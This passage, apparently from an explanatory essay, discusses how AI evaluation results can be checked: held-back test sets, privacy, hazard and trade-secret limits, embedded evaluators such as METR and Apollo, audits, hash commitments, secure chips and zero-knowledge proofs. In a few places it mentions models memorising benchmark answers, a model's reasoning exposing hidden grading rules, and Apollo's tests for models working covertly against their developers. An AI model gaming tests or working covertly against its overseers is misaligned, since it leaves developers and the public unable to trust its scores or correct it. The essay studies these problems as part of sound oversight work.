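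A held-back set helps because a model that has memorised the other problems should do worse on it, but 50 problems can reveal only fairly large differences. If a model can solve about a quarter of such problems, the standard error of the difference between its scores on the 50 and on the other 250 is √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)), or 6.7 points, so only a gap of about 13 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. The set could reveal widespread memorisation but would probably miss effects as small as those Singh measured. OpenAI was also due to receive the statements of the 50 problems, so in principle its staff could work out the answers.

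Errors in the problems turned out to be a larger weakness. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, appeared in June. Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in all. Outsiders might have reported many of these errors earlier if they could have read the problems, but publishing all the problems would have exposed the test to contamination. Epoch AI now publishes 12 problems, its prompt, its code and logs of models attempting those problems. Readers can use these to examine the method, but they can't determine the error rate in the other 326 problems from the 12 public ones.

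### Personal information and the breast-cancer dispute

Medical scans and chatbot conversations come from people who agreed only to limited uses of them or were never asked. Removing names doesn't always prevent these people from being identified, and nobody can recall a file once it is public. Researchers should therefore share such records only with people who are able and obliged to protect them. A dispute in *Nature* concerned what else researchers may withhold on these grounds.

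In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google published a paper in Nature on an AI system that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. Using scans from Britain and the United States, they reported that it outperformed radiologists in some settings. They did not release the model or its training code, and said the code depended too heavily on Google's internal systems.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that the written description was no substitute. The description omitted, for example, the learning rates of two of the system's three networks. Haibe-Kains compared this to listing a cake's ingredients without the amounts, according to The Batch's *Pushing for Reproducible Research*. The critics accepted that the scans might have to stay private, but wrote that Google should then release the model's predictions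 and the correct labels, and that at least some independent investigators should be able to examine the data.

In their reply, McKinney and colleagues pointed out that any researcher could apply for the British scans, their largest source, and that another group had already published results using them. The American hospital's ethics board had approved sharing its scans with Google as a trusted party, but Google was not free to pass them on. McKinney and colleagues supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They argued that most of the remaining code moved data around Google's own computers and was "of scant scientific value" to others. They would not release the model because regulators might class it as a medical device, because its parameters might reveal something about the patients, and because medical technology had to remain "a sustainable venture".

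These points are reasonable, but only some concern privacy, and the last is commercial. The reply did not directly address the request for predictions and labels, apart from a general remark about being cautious with anything derived from patient data. That request mattered most for checking the headline result. If Google had published one row per woman, with the AI's score, the radiologist's decision and whether she turned out to have cancer, anyone could have recounted the missed cancers and false alarms without seeing a scan, a name or an age. They would still have had to trust that each row was correct.

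A later study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), tested the system on mammograms from 115,973 women in Britain. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers found within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The images are not public, but researchers can apply for them, which takes 2 to 12 weeks. The paper also comes with statistical source data for its main tables and figures.

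Privacy can justify restricting access to scans, conversations and detailed personal histories. It seldom justifies withholding code, settings or totals, though a total that covers very few people can identify someone, such as a clinic's only patient with a rare cancer. It does not justify withholding a test made up of 500 invented questions.

### Material that could help someone cause harm

Some tests measure whether a model can produce information that would help someone make a biological weapon. A reader might learn one of the steps from a realistic question and its correct answer, and more from a transcript of a model succeeding. Very few readers would misuse this material, but those few could kill a great many people, and the publisher could not withdraw the material once it was out. Even a small chance of misuse can therefore outweigh the benefit of letting everyone check the test.

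Labs use tests of dangerous knowledge to support claims that a model is safe to release. But outsiders get the least data on the results where an error would be most dangerous, and the company that wants to release the model decides which data are too dangerous to publish. Test makers can publish questions about related but harmless knowledge instead, though these measure the danger less directly.

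A lab can release much of what readers need to check a biology test, such as the number of questions the model refused, without revealing anything about how to make a weapon. Suppose a lab reports that its model got 30% on 200 questions, below the 40% that human experts managed, and concludes that the model poses little risk. If the model refused 120 of the questions and got 60 of the other 80 right, it scored 75% on those it answered. It may have refused the harder ones, but readers who knew about the refusals would no longer take the 30% as a measure of what the model knows.

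The lab can also safely publish the number of questions and runs, the overall score, the number of experts and their scores, how often the graders agreed, and whether it switched off the model's safeguards for the test. Totals for broad subjects such as virology are usually harmless. A breakdown by narrow task is riskier, because an attacker could learn from it which steps an available model can help with. The lab also has good reason to withhold prompts that got past the safeguards. It can publish grades for individual questions if it shuffles the questions and attaches no descriptions.

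### Trade secrets

A company that cites trade secrecy is arguing that it paid to learn something, that competitors could copy it cheaply from the records, and that companies would do less research if this happened routinely. AI companies have used this argument most prominently to justify withholding their models' reasoning and training data.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI chose to show users only a model-written summary of this reasoning. Its reasons included user experience and "competitive advantage". It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which requires leaving it unaltered. It did not want to show users reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping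 rivals from training their own models on the reasoning. As a developer, he objected to not being able to see how the model had handled his prompts.

Readable reasoning can expose contamination, as GPT-5.2's did on SWE-bench Verified. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives another example from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents. One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and its instructions gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its reasoning included all four ranges that the hidden grading tests checked. While the model was working normally, its reasoning contained apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Making these counts required access to the reasoning. An automatic judge made them, so they may include mistakes.

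The competitive argument is strongest against publishing a model's reasoning in bulk, because a rival would want it for training. A lab would reveal much less to rivals by publishing a random sample or by letting an auditor read the reasoning in confidence.

The argument about training data has reached the courts. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data behind their generative models. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. That was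 not a final ruling. An appeals court heard the company's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The judge's criticism is a useful test for other appeals to secrecy. A lab should be able to explain what a competitor would learn from each record it withholds. A competitor might learn a great deal from a full list of training sources, but would learn almost nothing from 500 grades. A company that chooses to advertise a score can still keep its methods private, but it can't then expect readers to trust the score as much as one that others have checked.

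California's summaries would not help much with contamination in any case. As Popular AI explains, the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so readers could not look up a particular test. The developer could search its own data and publish the number of test questions it found, along with the rule it used to count a match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for such reports to become routine. They would still be self-reported, but the developer would not have to disclose anything about the rest of the data.

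### Ownership and cost

Sometimes a lab can't release data because the owner provided them on condition that the lab not pass them on. Breaking that promise could be unlawful, and owners would stop sharing data with researchers who broke it. This was true of both Google's American scans and Epoch AI's problems.

But researchers can negotiate better conditions before the work starts. Epoch AI conceded that it should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. OpenAI owned the data in that case and was also the company whose score needed checking, so it could have lifted the restriction itself. When an owner won't agree, researchers can still name the owner and explain how to apply for access, as McKinney and colleagues did for the British scans. They can usually also publish their own code and grades.

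A more ordinary obstacle is the work involved in releasing data. Someone has to remove passwords and private details, explain what each file contains and answer questions from strangers. If few people will ever open the files, that time might be better spent on new research.

When researchers withhold data to save time or money, anyone who wants to check the result has to generate the data again. Kapoor and colleagues published their logs, which spared other researchers the cost of running the agents again. Untidy files can also be useful. Haibe-Kains and colleagues suggested that Google could release code and documentation even if the code would not run elsewhere, or show how it worked on small artificial examples. Saving time and money is a serious reason to withhold transcripts when people would have to read thousands of them to remove private or dangerous passages, but a poor reason to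 withhold grades and settings that the harness has already saved.

The table shows how often each reason can justify keeping a record from the public.

| Record | Leakage | Personal data | Hazard | Trade secrets | Ownership | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall scores, numbers of runs and refusals | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Item-level grades, without the questions | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | No |
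| Settings and harness | Rarely | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Test items and answers | Yes, until the test is public or retired | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Transcripts, without hidden reasoning | If they quote private items | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Hidden reasoning | If it quotes private items | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |
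| Training data | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Often | Often | Often |

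## Checking a result without publishing the data

A lab that withholds records from the public can usually still show them to a few people in confidence. For example, an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can read private test questions without posting them online. A lab can also use cryptography to prove some claims about its records without showing the records to anyone.

A private check gives the public less than an open one. Anyone can run a computer check on the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and sceptics have good reason to try, so even readers who can't do it themselves benefit. When a trusted party checks a claim in private, readers learn only that it saw some records and reached a conclusion. They still have to judge how competent the party is, how much the lab let it see and whether it was free to publish bad news. Cryptographic proofs can let anyone recheck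 a claim, but only a narrow one, such as that a particular model produced a particular answer.

### What outside evaluators see

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external connections, shortly before release. They often get limited access and information, and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. For example, in the evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 that it summarised in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible, and ran a small number of its own tests. Its main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

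An *embedded* evaluator instead works with a company's internal systems, staff and documents, much as an employee would. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this is necessary because many risks depend on how a company uses and supervises its models internally, which outside tests can't reveal. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

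Several AI companies promised such access in September 2026, and Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access" the next month. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

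Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the task, these groups can see saved copies of a model from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. METR, for example, can set its own priorities, but its first assessment covers a single large training run.

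### Who chooses the evaluators and controls what they publish

Companies usually choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, a London firm that the consultancy Accenture bought in January 2026. Constantin reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest customer for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic wrote that the money for evaluators should come from pooled or government funds, neither of which exists yet.

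More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for more independence than that. Its conditions are that an evaluator has no other significant business with the company, accepts no payment that depends on its findings, and keeps full editorial control. Accenture does not appear to meet the first condition. The problem with Goodfire's role at OpenAI is different, because its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. They may make the models safer, but they give the public little information.

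In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who described a fear that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Another person told Reuters that the information labs most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

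Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published until at least 5 October, according to the two sources in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). One source added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose when the cuts were large.

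METR's publications support part of the Reuters account. Anthropic could review and edit the summary about Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, METR changed none of its conclusions, and the two had agreed the terms before Anthropic announced its new policy. For that review at least, Anthropic's reply to Reuters is closer to what Anthropic did than to what the terms allowed it to do.

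OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

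The earlier example of 14 surprising claims shows how much these terms matter. In that example, a reader could be 83% sure of any claim that passed the audit. If the lab can block publication but can't change the verdict, a published pass still justifies 83% confidence, but readers who never hear about the failed audits will go on giving about 8.5 false claims a 32% chance of being true. If the lab can instead get half of the failures rewritten as passes, a reader should be only 46% sure of a claim that passed.

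Blocked reports are easier to notice if evaluators announce every audit when it begins, because readers can then ask why no report followed. Readers cannot tell an edited report from an honest one unless the evaluator is allowed to disclose the edits.

### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised leads to useful results. An evaluator with access may still have no way to test a company's claims, and a list of the documents the evaluator saw gives readers no reason to believe a conclusion that those documents don't support.

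Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's stated safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four such claims, including that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers and that models have not attempted this during internal use. With claims like these, an evaluator knows which records to ask for, and readers know what would count as a failure. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

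Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to verify yet. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned during training to do well on that benchmark. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment, so the evidence itself should be public.

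This objection is much weaker for a score of 72% on 500 questions, because everyone agrees on how to recount the grades. It is a serious problem for a conclusion that a model is safe, because two competent evaluators could read the same files and disagree. If only one of them has access, the public will never learn that the other would have disagreed.

Audits also differ in how much they take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers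 of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Any audit a company can commission today therefore assumes some honesty on its part, which is reasonable when checking for most errors but not when checking for fraud.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions stop holding, since a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They would protect secrets by publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. A separate body would check the auditors, as one already does for the auditors of American public companies.

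### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace

METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows the benefits and limits of a private check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

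METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

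Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

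Outsiders could still use METR's published graph to examine its result. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user redrew the graph under different assumptions. If Anthropic's models made a one-off jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, the later trend was only 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new trend started ten weeks after the jump. dprkay still thought METR was probably right about the current pace, but thought the figure for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5.

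Choosing between these accounts requires knowing how much computation went into each model, and dprkay did not have those figures. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but dprkay could not tell whether this also ruled out a single jump. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears in METR's report only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

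It is hard to judge how much the hidden evidence improved METR's estimate of the pace. METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3, a range nearly as wide as the one from its different analyses of the index. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. The hidden evidence may have mattered more for the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which outsiders can hardly test.

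Private access let METR correct Anthropic's public account. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

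METR disagreed with Anthropic on other points too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) also pointed out, in a review of the previous risk report, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. An evaluator writing mainly to please Anthropic would probably have left out these criticisms, so they are a good reason to take METR's favourable findings seriously too.

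The same evaluator, METR, left fewer gaps in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Because reports by the same evaluator can differ in this way, it is safer to look for such a statement in each one.

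Qualifications can also get lost as a finding spreads. AP (2026) summarised METR as finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's claim covered only well-specified tasks and came with a wide range.

### Hash commitments

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that a private audit requires. The simplest tool is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit string. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string.

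A lab could use a hash to fix the details of its 500-question test in advance:

1. It puts the questions, reference answers, grading code, settings and planned number of runs into one file, and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the file's hash before it runs the test.
3. It runs the test and announces the score.
4. It later shows the file to an auditor, or to everyone once the test is retired. They compute the hash again and compare it with the published one.

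The random number prevents outsiders from working out a short file's contents from its hash. Without it, if the file held only a score on 500 questions, an outsider could hash all 501 possible scores and see which one matched.

A matching hash proves that the file existed when the lab published the hash and has not changed since. The lab can't have dropped awkward questions or altered the grading after seeing the results. But the hash does not prove that the lab used the file in the test, that the questions were good, or that the lab didn't run other tests as well. Hashing takes a fraction of a second for a test and minutes for the weights of a very large model.

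A lab can also commit to each question separately and combine the hashes in a tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. It publishes only that last hash. To reveal one of the 500 questions later, it publishes the question and nine other hashes from the tree, which let anyone confirm that the question was in the original set.

Outsiders can spot-check a private test if the lab first commits to all the questions and a public lottery draw then determines which ones it must reveal, so it can't pick the best. Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath. If it had revealed 20 at random at the start, about eight would have been faulty, and mathematicians might have noticed some of them. Rare faults are harder to find. If five of 500 questions are faulty, revealing 50 at random gives only a 41% chance of including even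 one of them. The revealed questions are also useless for future tests.

### Secure hardware

A commitment fixes what a lab planned to do, but outsiders also want to know what it actually ran. Some computer chips can help because they have a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, which the chip uses to sign a statement of what ran inside.

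This suits tests in which both sides have something to keep private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers want to protect their systems and evaluators want to protect their held-out questions. Secure hardware can keep each side's secrets from the other.

The lab and the test maker first agree on a harness and publish its hash. They load it into the protected area, and the chip signs a statement containing the hash of the loaded code. Each side checks this statement before sending anything. The lab then sends its encrypted model weights, and the test maker sends its encrypted questions. The harness decrypts both inside the protected area, runs the test and grades the answers. The only output is a signed statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, the questions and the harness.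 Anyone can check the signature against the chip manufacturer's public records.

If the chip works as intended, the statement proves that this harness, given this model and these questions, produced this score. It doesn't prove that the harness grades correctly, so someone still has to inspect the code. Readers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine. Researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in such chips, and a machine in the lab's building is less reassuring than one kept by a neutral party.

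Nvidia has built this protection into its main AI chips since the H100, and it usually slows large language models by only a few per cent. Memory limits the size of the model more than computation does, because the largest models need many chips and the connections between them must be protected too. Tests of agents that browse the web are harder to run this way because the websites are outside the protected area.

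### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It is a piece of data that lets anyone check that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it. Here, it would show that a model with a particular commitment produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights.

Such a proof can be quick to check because a random test catches almost any mistake in a large calculation. A language model spends most of its computation multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a lab claims that the product of matrices *A* and *B* is *C*, and each has 10,000 rows and columns. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about a trillion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether

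*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This random check takes about 300 million operations. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number *p*, a wrong matrix product *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. For a prime near 2⁶¹, that is less than one in a billion billion. Practical proof systems combine similar random checks with commitments, so the checker never sees the matrices.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a prototype called FlashProve. It produces a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that requires no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. A provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic says this could detect, for example, a service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. Such proofs could have settled the testers' doubts about which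 model was answering on Reflection 70B's private server.

Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. The model uses only about 17 billion of those parameters for each token, and a model that used all of them would probably be much slower to prove. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times the computing resources of running the model normally.

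At that speed, a proof for 500 answers of 2,000 tokens each would take about two and a half hours on one chip, not counting the text of the questions. If the model reasoned for 50,000 tokens on each question, the proof would take more than two and a half days. Those times are manageable for one important result but would be prohibitive for much larger tests. If the price rose in proportion, proving all of Kapoor and colleagues' agent runs would cost roughly $3 million to $4 million instead of $40,000.

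FlashProve's proofs cover the model's responses. To prove a score of 72%, a lab would take further steps:

1. It commits to the weights, the 500 questions and the reference answers.
2. It proves that the committed model produced each of the 500 responses to those questions.
3. It proves that the agreed grading rule marks 360 of the responses correct.
4. It publishes the commitments, the proof and the score, and keeps everything else private.

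The third step is easy for multiple-choice questions, because the program only has to compare letters and count matches. If a second language model grades the answers, the lab has to prove that model's calculations too. For an agent that uses websites or other outside tools, the proof could cover the agent's responses but not what happened in those tools.

### What the proofs leave open

The methods differ most in whom readers have to trust and what they cost.

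| Method | What readers can establish | Whom they have to trust | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluator | The evaluator's conclusion | The evaluator, and the lab for what it showed | Weeks or months of expert work |
| Hash commitment | A file has not changed since a given date | Nobody, for that statement | Almost none |
| Secure hardware | A given program, model and test produced a score | The chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine | Usually a few per cent |
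| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model produced given answers, or a score | Nobody, if the cryptography and software are sound | About 70 to 95 times the normal computation for FlashProve |

None of the technical methods shows that a test measures what the lab claims. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Even a perfect proof that a model scored 72% on legal questions answers only part of the second question. It does not show that the model can do a lawyer's job, and it would be just as valid if the questions had been in the training data.

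A proof about the tested model also doesn't show that customers get the same model. To show this, the lab could publish a single commitment to the weights and occasionally give customers proofs that their answers came from those weights. The model could still behave differently if its instructions, tools or filters were different, so the commitment would have to cover those as well.

Discarded runs are harder to rule out, because proof that one run happened doesn't show whether there were others. If an outside evaluator holds the questions and releases them only to secure hardware, for one run at a time, the lab can't run the test on its own and the evaluator can publish the number of attempts. The lab could still have used similar questions to choose which variant to submit.

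## Norms for releasing evaluation data

A lab can refuse most of the checks described so far, because nobody can make it admit an evaluator or publish a hash. Conferences, journals and governments have some power over a lab because they control things it may want, such as a place on the programme, a paper in *Nature*, or permission to sell a model. Their requirements differ, and the consequences of ignoring them differ even more.

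### Conference checklists and badges

Every paper submitted to NeurIPS must include a checklist about the research, and the organisers reject papers without one before review. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with the paper.

Two of the NeurIPS questions concern raw data. One is whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, and NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably. The other is whether the data and code are openly available. A "no" is acceptable here, and reviewers can't reject a paper just for omitting its code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

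For closed models, NeurIPS accepts that a company may limit access, for instance to registered users, but other researchers should still have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". A paper reporting the 72% could meet this requirement by describing the test well and naming a model snapshot that customers can use. It would not have to include the 500 grades, and the guidance sets no minimum time for keeping the snapshot available.

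NeurIPS is stricter with papers whose main contribution is a dataset or a way of testing models. Its 2026 Evaluations & Datasets track requires authors to make any new dataset available at submission, in a place where reviewers can get it without contacting them. Authors must also provide code when the contribution is a working tool such as a benchmark suite. The organisers can reject a paper that doesn't comply. The data must be public by the time authors send in the final version.

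In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2026) also lets authors keep some test questions private to avoid contamination, but the public part of the dataset must be the main contribution. Authors may restrict access to sensitive data, such as medical records, if a large section of the public can apply, approval is quick and the arrangement will last for years. Restricting access to shield data for other reasons is grounds for rejection. If authors promise to publish a dataset and then don't, the conference may remove the paper from its proceedings.

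Those penalties apply only to new datasets and tools. A team that runs commercial models on someone else's public benchmark introduces no dataset, so it can follow the rules without releasing any transcripts.

The ACM uses badges to reward authors for sharing their files. Committees at its conferences award them after checking a paper's artefacts, meaning the code, data and other files behind it. Sysartifacts' *Badges* defines "Available" as meaning that the files are in a public archive, "Functional" that they are documented, complete and usable, and "Reproduced" that another team has obtained the main results with the authors' files.

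According to *Badges*, from the ACM conference on AI systems CAIS, authors who can't publish their software or hardware can still earn both the "Functional" and "Reproduced" badges. If a lab kept its harness private, the evaluators would run it and confirm that it gives the published figure. They expect one script per experiment, no more than a few minutes of hands-on work, and a note of whether the authors discarded any raw data. A promise to publish the files later doesn't earn the "Available" badge.

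Authors who ignore these norms just don't get a badge. POPL, a programming-languages conference that has evaluated artefacts since 2015, encourages authors to take part but doesn't require it. A badge also doesn't prove that a paper is right. Thirteen software-engineering papers had earned badges even though their printed tables didn't match their own data.

### AlphaFold 3 and *Nature*

Journal editors can require code before they publish a paper, but in May 2024 the editors of *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 without it. AlphaFold 3 is a program that predicts the shapes of proteins together with the DNA, drugs and other molecules that bind to them. Instead of the code, DeepMind offered a free website for non-commercial use and pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that a computer can't run.

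In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to the journal, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected to the publication of the AlphaFold3 paper without its code. They disclosed that one of the ten signatories, Roland Dunbrack, had refereed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The AlphaFold3 website allowed ten predictions a day. It also didn't accept new drug-like molecules, so outsiders couldn't test one of the paper's central claims. Turning the paper's pseudocode into a working program would take months. The signatories thought this level of disclosure was fine for a company's website but not for a scientific journal.

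In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024), *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision to publish the work without its code. The journal's policy aims to make code available "upon reasonable request", but the editors allow exceptions after weighing matters such as biosecurity. An editorial on 22 May added that publishing research from private companies promotes the sharing and verification of knowledge. A critic replied in an opinion piece for Undark that it was unclear how anyone could verify research without the tools.

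After more than 500 people had signed, the protest led the AlphaFold 3 team to promise on X that it would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The protest later passed 1,000 signatures, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. An update to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) gives 11 November as the release date for the code and weights. Researchers had to apply for the weights, which took two or three days, according to a message Tom (2024) sent to a mailing list at the University of California, San Francisco. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) updated the *Nature* paper later that month.

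The critics were right about the drug molecules, but the website allowed some independent testing. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson assessed the program in a competition where entrants predict unpublished structures, when it was available only as a web server. Outsiders could therefore measure its accuracy on many targets without seeing any code, much as a customer can rerun a benchmark on a closed model, but they couldn't find out why it failed or build on it.

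DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 under pressure from users, including a letter signed by 1,000 people, after the journal had waived its own rule on sharing code. Thousands of biologists wanted to run the model, and DeepMind had reason to keep their goodwill. A study that left 500 grades out of its released evaluation data would probably not draw a similar letter.

### STREAM and the Transparency Index

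For results that companies publish themselves, the main pressure comes from voluntary standards and public scoring.

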